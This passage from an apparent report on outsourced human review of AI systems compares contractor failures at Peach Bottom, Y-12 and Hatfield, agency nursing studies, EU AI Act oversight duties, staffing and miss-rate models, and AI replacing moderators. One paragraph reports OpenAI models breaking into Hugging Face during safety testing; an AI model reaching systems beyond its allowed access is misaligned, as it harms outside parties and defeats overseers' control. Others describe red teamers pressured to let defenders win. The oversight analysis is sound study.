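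NRC (2007) blamed Exelon for overseeing the contract poorly, Wackenhut for supervising its staff poorly, and the guards for sleeping and not reporting each other. It also blamed conditions in the ready room, where supervisors could not check unannounced because the door was locked and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside. In April a plant committee had refused to spend $150,000 on renovating the room. Moving the guards to a larger room with a better temperature in July was not enough, since the last film of guards sleeping dates from August.

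Exelon ended the contract and had its own guards in place by 1 November 2007. It had also put supervisors in the ready room around the clock, and the NRC had stepped up its inspections. As with American airport screening after 2001, several things changed at once, so nobody can tell whether the change of employer improved anything. NRC inspectors concluded that the sleeping had not significantly weakened the plant's security, and NRC (2008) rated the failure's significance as low to moderate.

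Long hours may have been as important as the contract. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, cited an internal email as evidence that guards were working 60 hours a week even after the videos came out. POGO (2007) argued that such abuses had gone on for years under the NRC's oversight and that Wackenhut was not solely to blame. Exelon had found that the guards' average hours were below the NRC's limits, but those limits were looser than the ones that came into force in 2009, so the email and Exelon's finding could both be accurate.

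The same fear would lead AI reviewers to hide misses. Suppose a reviewer realises that a conversation she passed the day before contained a threat. If she reports it, the client can still act, but her accuracy score drops and she may lose her job. If she says nothing, probably nobody will find out. Her vendor faces the same choice, because it could lose the contract if it tells the client. If half of reviewers report such mistakes and half of vendors pass the reports on, the client hears about a quarter of them. An employee may be afraid too, but her report doesn't have to go through a vendor.

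### Two contractors at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee, owned by the Department of Energy (DOE), processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) planned to spend about $150 million on security there in the 2012 financial year. Early on 28 July 2012, three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds highly enriched uranium. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes how they got that far.

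NNSA had one contractor to run the site, including its cameras and alarms, and another, WSI, to supply the guards, so the guards who needed the cameras worked for a different firm from the people who repaired them. A camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been broken for about six months. The site contractor had not classed cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait, although at least one other nuclear weapons site did. WSI had raised many concerns about a new $85 million security system, but the site contractor's project manager put off many of them as improvements to make later. Guards often discovered that equipment was broken only when they tried to use it.

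NNSA could not see how bad things were. Its officials said they had instructions not to assess how the contractors did their work. The officials also believed they could not order repairs as long as the contractors had a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look. The site's reports to headquarters relied on the contractors' self-assessments, and Y-12 scored highly. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that NNSA had approved the self-monitoring system at Y-12 as meeting expectations, although the system was not fully working.

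Some of the failures had little to do with the contracts. One guard looked at a camera image of the intruders without noticing them, and another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the protesters hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers. A senior NNSA official thought that false alarms and over-reliance on substitutes for broken equipment might have made the guards complacent. NNSA had also told Y-12 in December 2011 to plan for a smaller security budget, and WSI had stopped its nightly patrols inside the site and planned to cut 70 jobs. Maintenance workers had to install the new system and repair the old equipment without extra staff.

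A month after the break-in at Y-12, inspectors planned to test the guards' knowledge, but the day before the test a copy turned up in a patrol vehicle belonging to WSI, the security contractor. According to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012), many WSI staff, including captains and lieutenants, had received the questions and answers. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat, but doubted the testimony of contractors who denied any such intention. According to a report by the DOE Office of Inspector General, an email circulating the test had asked only whether the questions suited Y-12 and gave no detailed instructions on keeping them secret. Clients of AI vendors will face the same problem with test items they plant in reviewers' work. The vendor's experienced staff are often the best people to judge whether an item is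 fair, but once they have seen it, they can't keep it from influencing their work or their training of others.

NNSA kept using contractors rather than its own employees, but it moved the guards' contract under the site contractor so that one firm was responsible for both the guards and the cameras. WSI had grown out of Wackenhut, so Peach Bottom and Y-12 are not entirely independent examples of how contractors behave.

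### British railways after Hatfield

On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack owned the line and Balfour Beatty maintained it. Both firms knew that the rail was in bad condition, and new rail was available, but nobody had installed it or slowed the trains. The official investigation blamed Balfour Beatty for poor inspection and maintenance, and Railtrack for managing Balfour Beatty badly.

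Railtrack started without most of the engineers who knew the track, because British Rail's maintenance staff had gone to the contractors. After the Hatfield derailment, it did not know how many other rails were about to break, so it imposed more than a thousand emergency speed limits, which disrupted trains for months. A client that outsources all of its reviewing could similarly lose the staff who can tell good reviewing from bad.

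Network Rail replaced Railtrack in 2002 and brought maintenance in-house over the next two years. The number of broken rails fell by more than half between Hatfield and 2004, but most of the drop came while contractors still did the maintenance, as the railway replaced far more of its worn rail. In February 2007, after maintenance had moved in-house, a train derailed at Grayrigg in Cumbria because of faulty points, killing one passenger. Network Rail's own staff had missed a scheduled inspection of the points five days earlier.

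### Contracts, money and supervision

The table separates faults that arose from the contract from faults that could happen with in-house staff.

| Case | Faults arising from the contract | Faults possible with in-house staff | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | Exelon oversaw Wackenhut poorly | Long shifts, fear of supervisors, a room nobody could see into | Exelon hired its own guards and supervised them more closely |
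| Y-12 | Separate firms ran the guards and the cameras, and graded themselves | Fewer patrols, slow repairs, frequent false alarms | One contractor took charge of both |
| Hatfield | Railtrack knew too little to check Balfour Beatty's work | A delay in replacing the rail, and no speed limit | Network Rail replaced more rail, then took maintenance in-house |

The effects of using contractors can only be roughly separated from the effects of tight budgets, because firms often outsource to save money. One way to separate them is to imagine that the client had paid twice as much. At Y-12, the broken camera would probably have been repaired sooner, but the guards' employer would still have had no say over which repairs came first. At Peach Bottom, Exelon could have paid for more guards and shorter shifts, but the guards might still have been afraid to report a sleeping colleague.

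These cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because something went wrong, and there is no matching list of contractors who did the job well or employees who fell asleep unnoticed. They show how outsourcing can contribute to a failure, but not how often it does.

Interviews with staffing agencies show more ordinary ways that duties get lost between two firms. *A staffing perspective on barriers to and facilitators of temporary worker safety* (Menger‐Ogle, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with representatives of 15 US agencies that supply temporary workers to other companies. All 15 said that clients treat temporary workers differently from their own staff, much as O'Connor and colleagues describe. One said that clients think it isn't worth training someone who will be there "20-something days". Ten said that clients change a worker's job without telling the agency.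 Some of them explained that the client's head office signs the contract, and the manager in charge of the worker never learns its terms.

The agencies have an interest in blaming their clients, and the interviews concerned injuries rather than errors. But a similar gap could easily arise in AI review. A vendor might recruit and train reviewers to judge harassment, and the client might then fill their queue with conversations about suicide. The vendor would not know that its training no longer fit the work, and the client might assume that the reviewers had been trained for it.

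### Agency nurses and patients

Hospitals allow a better test, because agency nurses and permanent nurses often do the same job on the same ward. *Temporary Nurse Staffing in the Context of Nursing Shortages* (Pappa, Giga and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies of temporary nursing, 17 of them American. Some found that patients did worse where hospitals used more temporary nurses, and others found no difference.

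Hospitals hire temporary nurses mainly when they are already under strain. Suppose a flu outbreak fills a ward and three permanent nurses fall ill. The hospital brings in agency nurses, and more patients die that month. A simple comparison would link the deaths to the agency nurses, although the outbreak caused both the deaths and the hiring. Researchers call this confounding by indication. They try to remove it by comparing hospitals with similar patients, staffing levels and working conditions.

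In several studies the link weakened or disappeared after such adjustments. A 2013 study found that hospitals with more agency nurses had no more deaths than others once it accounted for staffing and the work environment. Another found no significant link with deaths, medication errors, falls, pressure ulcers or patient satisfaction, and a third found none with two common infections in intensive care.

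In hospitals, harm is linked mostly to heavy use of temporary staff. In one study, wards where outside temporary nurses worked more than 15 per cent of nursing hours reported more patient falls. In another, heavy use of temporary nurses was linked to deaths but modest use was not. That study combined agency nurses with the hospitals' own on-call nurses, so it is weak evidence about agency nurses specifically. A 2025 study of ten safety indicators linked agency hours to some of them, particularly pressure ulcers and bleeding around the time of surgery. Testing ten independent indicators at the usual 5 per cent level carries a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive, so isolated findings need confirmation.

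A large 2024 study estimated that filling gaps with temporary nurses reduced the risk of death on short-staffed wards, though not to the level of wards with enough permanent nurses. Similarly, a vendor's reviewers may be worse than experienced employees but still much better than no reviewers.

Pappa and colleagues conclude that temporary nurses are not inherently unsafe. They put more weight on whether nurses know the ward's computer systems and routines, and whom to call in an emergency. A ward that brings back the same agency nurses each month may do better than one that uses different nurses each time. Their narrative review did not formally score the quality of the studies, and almost all of the evidence is observational, so imperfect adjustment for other factors could hide real harm or exaggerate it.

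The null results apply only partly to AI reviewers. Agency nurses hold the same licence as their permanent colleagues, work beside them and can ask them questions. They usually aren't paid per patient. Reviewers may have none of these advantages when a client outsources a whole queue. The nursing studies suggest that a temporary contract does little damage by itself, but they don't test payment by the case, secrecy or a team with no permanent staff.

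### Red teamers who are supposed to lose

A client that hires a red team is paying it to find flaws in the client's own product. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work, two of them at outside firms. One of the two said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The other, who worked on a weather-forecasting product, said that leaders ordered his team to stop its attack after it found a basic design flaw the defenders couldn't fix.

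We can't tell from two anonymous accounts how common this is, and in-house red teamers faced pressure too. One who tested a virtual try-on app said that poor early results brought a lot of pressure, and that people joked about the product director and the red team always being on opposite sides. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, so that regulators would go after someone else first. Timing was part of the problem, because in 11 of the interviews testing began only after the software was finished, when any serious finding meant expensive rework.

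One interviewee said that in-house red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults that follow from the training, and so become predictable. An outside team may find different faults, but it has more to lose by reporting them, because a vendor that annoys a product director may not get another contract, while an employee who does so usually keeps their job.

Independent organisations that test new models have a similar weakness even if the developer doesn't pay them, because they need its permission to see the model before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, says that developers give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". A tester may therefore worry that publishing an embarrassing result will end its access. Axios does not report that anyone softened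 a finding for this reason. It does report that some testers now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. The short deadlines alone could cause testers to miss faults.

Testing can also harm people outside both firms. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When a developer and an outside firm run such a test together, each may assume that the other has made sure the models can't reach anyone else's systems. As at Y-12, both firms may do their own part correctly and still leave a gap between them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a disagreement about who is responsible for such precautions. Clients had asked his firm for a harder cybersecurity test, and he thought running one responsibly would require buying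 expensive information. One developer dismissed the concern and suggested its model could look for what it needed on the open internet.

### Who answers for oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It gives separate duties to the company that develops a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

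Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, guard against trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This will help little if the two people, like most of the nurses who checked each other's doses, don't judge independently.

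Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. They are free to organise the oversight by hiring a vendor, but the article does not move the duty to the vendor. A bank that outsources the checking of its loan software would still be responsible for the checkers' training. Breaches of either article can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of global annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

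None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules that were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

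The articles set no minimum hours of training, maximum miss rate or minimum tenure, so regulators and courts will have to decide what "necessary" means. Authority may be the hardest requirement for an outsourced team to meet, because a reviewer has little power to stop a bad decision if the verdict has to pass through a vendor and an intermediary before anyone at the bank can act on it.

Most of the people who check deployed chatbots fall outside these articles, because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. Driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle law. For those workers, responsibility depends largely on contracts and ordinary liability law, which do not necessarily free the client from liability. After the Hatfield rail accident, an English court fined the contractor, Balfour Beatty, £10 million, reduced on appeal to £7.5 million, and fined Network Rail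 £3.5 million for Railtrack's part in the accident.

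## Staffing arrangements that keep review reliable

For AI systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the contract between client and vendor sets most of the reviewers' working conditions, so the client can change many of them in its next contract. Nobody appears to have measured how the arrangements below affect errors among people who check AI. The evidence comes from other workplaces, and for some arrangements it is little more than arithmetic.

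### A permanent core and a trained reserve

A client can avoid filling a sudden peak with novices by keeping enough permanent reviewers for an ordinary week and paying a vendor to keep a reserve of people who already know the queue. Suppose a product launch raises the volume from 50,000 conversations a day to 70,000 for 60 days. The 125 regular reviewers, who miss 10 per cent of harmful conversations, then need 50 helpers. If the helpers are novices who miss 30 per cent, the whole team misses 15.7 per cent. Over the 60 days, it misses 240 more harmful conversations than it would if the helpers were as good as the regulars.

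Reserve reviewers lose their skill if they work only during launches. If 50 reserve reviewers each worked 56 hours a quarter, the minimum for a US reactor operator, they would work about as many hours as five full-time staff. They would review real conversations during those hours, so the extra cost would be mostly a retainer and some training. The closest evidence is on agency nurses. Researchers found harm mainly at hospitals that relied on them heavily. Nobody seems to have compared a standing reserve with reviewers new to the team.

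### Longer contracts, staggered end dates and better pay

Under the earlier novice-share model, half of the staff on six-month contracts are novices, compared with a sixth of those on 18-month contracts. Staggering the end dates keeps that average the same but spreads the novices evenly over time. If 120 reviewers on 18-month contracts all start on the same day, they are all novices for the first three months and none are for the next 15. If 20 start every three months, the team always has 20 novices and 100 experienced reviewers they can ask. The client avoids a bad first quarter and doesn't lose everyone who remembers the old disputes on the same day.

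Long contracts move risk to the vendor, which will want a higher price or a guaranteed minimum of work. A client that can't forecast its needs 18 months ahead could guarantee work for the core staff and use the reserve staff to cover peaks. The vendor should have to offer long assignments, but workers should stay free to leave, because a penalty for resigning would mostly retain people who have stopped caring about the job.

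Better pay also reduces turnover. In 2000 San Francisco's airport set pay and training standards for contractors whose staff affected security. Michael Reich, Peter Hall and Ken Jacobs, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that turnover among security screeners fell from about 95 per cent a year to 19 per cent as their average pay rose from $6.45 an hour to $10. If 125 reviewers responded the same way, the share of novices would drop from 21 to 5 per cent, and the team would miss about 600 fewer harmful conversations a year. The raise would cost about $920,000, or roughly $1,500 for each extra conversation caught, before any savings on recruitment. But the dot-com boom was ending in San Francisco at about that time, which may have made screeners keener to keep their jobs. The researchers also did not measure how many weapons the screeners found.

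A retention bonus works better when paid in small instalments. A lump sum after 12 months would probably cause many staff to resign in the thirteenth month, as payday did in the Chinese factory.

### Training and overlap on paid time

Vendors that pay only for finished cases have little reason to train anyone, so the contract needs a separate hourly rate for training. Four hours a month for each of 125 reviewers would cost about as much as three full-time jobs. At the usual 72 seconds a case, a reviewer could judge 200 practice cases in four hours. If half were harmful, the reviewer would see 100 harmful cases a month in training, compared with about eight in the ordinary queue. The practice cases can focus on topics that rarely appear in the queue, such as biological weapons.

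The client can also require reviewers to pass a test in each subject before they judge it alone, much as Waymo certifies agents for particular kinds of question. Anyone who later fails a quarterly test would work under supervision until they pass. The evidence that practice helps is fairly good, since airport screeners found more weapons during a burst of bags that contained many. The evidence from the nuclear plants for requalification as a whole system is weaker.

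During a paid overlap, the new worker sits beside the departing one for a few weeks. They go through disputed cases together, and the departing worker explains which rules the client has changed without writing them down. The overlap costs one extra salary while it lasts. The hospital trials of handovers suggest that people pass on more when they have time and a structure, but those handovers took minutes, and nobody has measured the effect of a month-long overlap.

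### Crews, hours and rotation

The flight-crew evidence supports keeping monitors who share a control room in the same crew. Second checkers should rotate about once a month and be trained by a different person from the first checkers, so that their verdicts stay independent. Both rules require little beyond some extra scheduling work. The vendor must also agree not to move people to another client's project without notice.

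The evidence that long hours cause errors is strong, but the ROSTERS trial suggests that shorter shifts can increase errors if each person gets more work. A contract that limits hours therefore has to pay for more people or reduce the number of cases. Limiting shifts to 12 hours and the average week to 54 hours, similar to the US rules for nuclear plant workers, would prevent the worst schedules but wouldn't guarantee that reviewers are rested.

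Rotating tasks helps with monotony. Giving monitors the half-hour rests that worked for Mackworth's volunteers would require two people on every shift, and so 12 employees instead of six for a desk staffed around the clock. The vendor could use some of the extra staff time by giving the off-watch monitor reviewing work, but reviewing isn't rest, and Mackworth did not test whether switching to other work has the same benefit.

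Rotation also spreads distressing material more evenly. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, surveyed 206 content moderators for *The People Behind the Screens*, and 81 per cent said their employer needs to do more for their mental health. The union and an alliance of moderators then drew up eight protocols. According to TIME, these would limit daily exposure to traumatic content, abolish "unrealistic" quotas and provide mental health support for at least two years after a moderator leaves. The union's *Tech Workers Rising* also recommends blurring images or showing them in grey, which wouldn't help someone who reads text. The protocols are union campaign demands and don't include measurements of their effect on errors. A client would adopt them mainly for the workers' sake, though they may also reduce staff turnover.

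### Reporting a mistake and stopping a system

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA, which penalises pilots, does not run the scheme, but it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A vendor could set up a similar scheme for its reviewers. A reviewer who realised she had passed a threat the day before could reopen the case, and the miss would not count against her score or the vendor's. Reviewers could not report misses on seeded test items afterwards, so careless reviewers would still fail those.

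Such a scheme costs almost nothing to run, but it requires giving up the power to punish people for what they admit. A client that gets no reports should worry, since even the careful team of 125 misses five harmful conversations a day. Pilots clearly use their scheme, but nobody can calculate how many accidents it has prevented.

Reviewers also need someone at the client to call. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of its section. A client could similarly let reviewers suspend one user's session immediately, and keep an employee on call who must answer within, say, 15 minutes and can switch off a whole feature. Letting every reviewer shut down the product would be reckless, because 125 reviewers with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent raise 999 false flags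 a day. The client probably already has engineers on call for outages, so the main cost is training them to take a contractor's call seriously.

### What overseers ask for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few studies of oversight as a job, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They asked 12 students and researchers in Germany, all of whom had graded exams before, to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. At first, most graded every answer themselves and compared their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and some said they felt useless, bored or tired.

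In discussion, the participants asked for clear information about their role and who would be responsible for a wrong grade. They wanted to know where the AI tended to fail so that they could start with those answers. They also wanted their work to matter to somebody. One participant who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed enjoyed the work more than others in the group, while another felt bad about taking marks away. All four groups wanted some social contact while they worked, and two wanted to compare unusual answers with other overseers.

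They then designed screens on paper. Two groups removed the button for accepting each grade because it tempted them to regrade everything. Removing it would be a bad idea in safety review, where every conversation needs a verdict, but their habit of sorting answers by the AI's confidence would work well there. Some groups also wanted a friendly, human-like AI to talk to, but Faas and colleagues warn that this could make overseers trust the AI too much.

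The participants weren't outsourced, had no contracts to lose and worked for only 20 minutes, and the researchers did not measure how many errors they caught. Still, several of their requests are easy for a client to meet. The client can tell reviewers which product they are checking, show them what happened to the cases they flagged, and let them discuss a case once each has recorded a verdict. Faas and colleagues also cite Sterz and colleagues, who argue that overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a fault, self-control and the right intentions. An exhausted reviewer who is paid by the case and works for an unnamed client may lack all four.

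### Terms and monthly figures

The table states the arrangements as contract terms and pairs each with a figure the vendor should report every month. The numbers in the terms are starting points for negotiation, since the research doesn't support exact ones.

| Contract term | Monthly figure |
|---|---|
| The vendor offers assignments of at least 18 months, and no more than a sixth of them end in any quarter | Share of hours by people with under three months, three to 12 months and over 12 months on this client's queue |
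| The vendor pays by the hour, at a rate no lower than an agreed local wage | Turnover over the past 12 months, with resignations, dismissals and expired contracts counted separately |
| Nobody works more than 12 hours a shift or an average of 54 hours a week | Hours beyond the roster as a share of all hours, and the longest week anybody worked |
| Everyone gets four paid hours of training a month and requalifies every quarter | Miss rate on seeded harmful items, with its margin of error, for novices and experienced staff separately |
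| The vendor starts recruiting before a known end date | Average number of days that a post stands empty |

The figures can also be checked against one another. At 100 per cent turnover and eight weeks to fill each post, the remaining staff have to work about 15 per cent more. If a vendor reports those two numbers and no overtime, it has probably left shifts uncovered, cut the time for each case or failed to count some of the hours worked.

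The margin of error matters because small teams produce few test results. Suppose a team of six people judges 365 harmful test items in a month and misses 55 of them. Its miss rate is 15 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 19 per cent, so a rate of 18 per cent the following month would not prove that the team had got worse. For one team member, who judges about 61 items, the margin is roughly nine points either way.

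The client should write and keep the answer key for the test items so that vendor staff can't share it, as they did at Y-12. It should promise not to cut payments over mistakes the vendor reports itself. It should also pay the outgoing team for a few weeks after the contract ends, so that the new vendor's inexperienced staff have people to ask.

### One desk, three plans

Suppose a client needs one reviewer on duty at all times and has three staffing plans to choose from. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

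- The reviewer on duty judges 50 conversations an hour, or 438,000 a year, of which 438 are harmful.
- Covering the desk takes six full-time people, as calculated earlier.
- Reviewers miss 30 per cent of harmful conversations in their first three months and 10 per cent after that.
- Every recruit gets two weeks' paid training before starting, and the employer fills every post at once.
- People on fixed-term contracts stay to the end, while permanent employees leave at random at 20 per cent a year.

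Under the six-month plan, vendor staff work six-month contracts without renewal, and one person judges each conversation.

Under the 18-month plan, each newcomer first spends a paid month alongside the person they replace, who makes the final decision on every case. The newcomer then works alone for 18 months and is considered a novice for the first two.

Under the mixed plan, four permanent employees do two-thirds of the work, and a vendor's reserve on 18-month contracts, without overlap, does the rest. Software ranks all the conversations by how harmful they look, and a second reviewer reads the top 5 per cent without seeing the first verdict, which takes 8.4 hours a week. The plan assumes that this 5 per cent contains half of the harmful conversations. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found that software ranked about half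 of the hateful tweets on Twitter in the top 3.2 per cent, so the plan's assumption is slightly cautious by comparison. The second reviewers are experienced and miss 10 per cent of harmful conversations on their own. With 20 per cent dependence between their errors and the first reviewer's, they miss 28 per cent of what the first reviewer missed.

| Plan | Paid posts | Recruits a year | Share of novices at the desk | Miss rate | Harmful conversations missed a year |
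|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month contracts | 6.5 | 12 | 50% | 20% | 88 |
| 18-month contracts with overlap | 6.5 | 4 | 11% | 12% | 54 |
| Mixed core and reserve, with second checks | 6.4 | 2 | 9% | 7.5% | 33 |
| Six-month contracts, with second checks | 6.8 | 12 | 50% | 13% | 56 |
| 18-month contracts with overlap, with second checks | 6.8 | 4 | 11% | 8% | 34 |

The three plans need almost the same number of paid posts. Six-month contracts avoid the cost of overlap, but the money saved goes to training 12 recruits a year.

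In the last two rows, adding second checks to the 18-month plan brings it within one missed conversation a year of the mixed plan. If a permanent employee costs twice as much as a vendor's reviewer, the mixed plan costs about 50 per cent more than the 18-month plan with second checks. Longer stays are therefore the only reason in this calculation to bring the work in-house. The best reason, which the calculation leaves out, is that a client with no reviewers of its own may end up like Railtrack, unable to tell good work from bad. One or two employees on the desk might be enough to prevent that.

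The first two plans differ by 34 conversations. Only about five of those come from overlap, and the rest come from the longer contracts. But the model includes only the newcomer's inexperience and leaves out the unwritten knowledge that overlap is meant to preserve.

These results depend on the assumptions. If novices missed 15 per cent instead of 30, the six-month plan would miss 55 conversations a year, the 18-month plan 46 and the mixed plan 29. Longer contracts would then matter much less, while second checks would prevent nearly as many misses as before. If half the people on the 18-month plan left after six months at the desk, that plan would miss 58 instead of 54. If the software ranked conversations poorly, perhaps because it had little training data in the language, the top 5 per cent might hold only a fifth of the harmful conversations. Second checks in the mixed plan would then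 catch seven harmful conversations instead of 18 or 19.

### Reasons to outsource

Language coverage is probably the best reason to use a vendor. Suppose a chatbot has 200 conversations a day in Tagalog. One person can read them in four hours, but covering the language round the clock takes six people. A vendor with four clients who need this coverage can share the same six people among them. Until recently Meta's moderation covered about 80 languages, which at six people each would take at least 480 reviewers, even if there were few posts.

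Vendors can add staff faster than a client's own personnel department can. A vendor with several clients can move trained staff between them when the clients' launches fall at different times, although those staff will still be new to the queue they join.

An outside reviewer has no financial stake in the product and no friends on the team that built it, so a vendor may judge it more honestly than the developer's own staff. That independence is fragile. For example, one Chinese red teamer's boss hinted that the team should lose. The vendor's independence would be more secure if its contract ran for a fixed period regardless of the findings and if the results went to someone outside the product team, such as the client's board or an auditor.

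If a vendor's reviewer costs half as much as an employee, a client can have two people read every conversation for the price of one employee. Suppose the vendor's reviewers each miss 20 per cent and their dependence is 20 per cent. Together they miss 7.2 per cent, less than a single employee who misses 10 per cent, though they raise nearly twice as many false flags. The advantage disappears once dependence reaches 37.5 per cent. Vendors are often cheap because they pay badly, and the experience of the San Francisco screeners suggests that badly paid people soon leave, so the saving may shrink over time.

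### Replacing the reviewers with AI

Meta (2026) said in a March 2026 blog post that it planned to rely less on vendors and to deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules over the next few years. It expects these systems to take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare people some of the worst material. People will still make the decisions that Meta considers most serious, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

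According to the post, Meta will deploy each system once it has consistently beaten current methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* quoted this condition as if the systems had already met it. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Axios, reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, states that Meta plans to raise AI's share of review requests above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year, and that external contractors are already losing their jobs.

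According to Meta's figures, its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams in early tests and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. The Decoder describes later tests in which Meta's language models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and caught 10 per cent more violations.

Those numbers are hard to interpret because Meta hasn't published the number of cases, how common violations were among them, or who decided the right answers. If the AI found twice as much solicitation, the review teams must have missed at least half of it, but they may never have seen most of those posts. In that case, the test measured how much each side looked at and is weak evidence of who judges better. Some employees doubt the results, and one told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that the rollout has too little oversight.

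Three tests from outside Meta had more mixed results. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 social media videos, sorted for advertisers who want to avoid subjects such as drugs or war. The reviewers cost $974, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two most accurate models, cost $56. People missed 3 per cent of the risky videos and the model missed 2 per cent. But the published scores imply that people wrongly flagged about 2.4 per cent of the safe videos and the model about 23 per cent. These false flags looked minor because more than half of the videos were risky. In a daily queue of 50,000 conversations, 50 of them harmful, those rates would produce about 1,200 false flags from people and 11,000 from the AI.

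The human scores may also be too high, because a senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' verdicts and may have been inclined to agree with them. All the researchers work for Zefr, which sells this kind of classification. The models are now old.

Newer models raise far fewer false alarms, at least on a different task. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled disagreements. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 missed about a third of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged between 1 and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 missed 42 per cent of the harmful posts. Fewer than 30 posts in the sample were harmful, so Gemini's true miss rate could plausibly be from a fifth to a half.

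Bluesky's own moderation, which combines automated tools with human moderators, missed 88 per cent of the harmful posts in the same sample, but everything it flagged was harmful. As with Meta's solicitation figures, most of those misses were probably posts that no person ever read. The AI models did much better when the researchers gave them Bluesky's detailed rules, which cut the number of posts they flagged by about half. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, did much worse than the general model it is based on.

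The best argument for using vendors is that they can cover many languages, though Meta claims that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online. Tonneau and colleagues tested whether AI could find hateful tweets without human help, using 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in 2022 and labelled by native speakers. Every model either flagged many harmless tweets or missed many hateful ones, and performance was particularly poor in non-European languages. The newest model tested was GPT-5.1. Better models have come out since, but Meta has published no results by language that would show whether its own systems have overcome these problems.

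Tonneau and colleagues recommend using AI to choose what reviewers read and leaving the decisions to the reviewers. In their simulation, this arrangement prevented only 24.5 per cent of users' engagement with hateful tweets at Twitter's reported staffing levels, so it still needs many reviewers. Arabic needed at least ten times as many reviewers as German for a similar result.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes software that predicts when an AI moderator is likely to be wrong and sends those cases to people. This gave better accuracy for the money than existing ways of measuring an AI's uncertainty.

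AI reviewers need checking as much as people do. A good overall score can hide a rule that the model applies badly, as *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found with four models on four sets of moderation data. A client should therefore score an AI reviewer separately on each rule and in each language, and measure how often it misses the same cases as the human reviewers it works with. Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, so the models may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes.

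Testing an AI reviewer is much quicker than testing a human one. One of the open models in the Bluesky study judged about 49 posts a minute, so it could work through 10,000 harmful test items in under three and a half hours, while a person who sees four a day would need about ten years. The client has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because that amounts to replacing the whole team at once. Meta, for example, has already told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. People who know the rules well still have to agree on the right answers to the 10,000 items.
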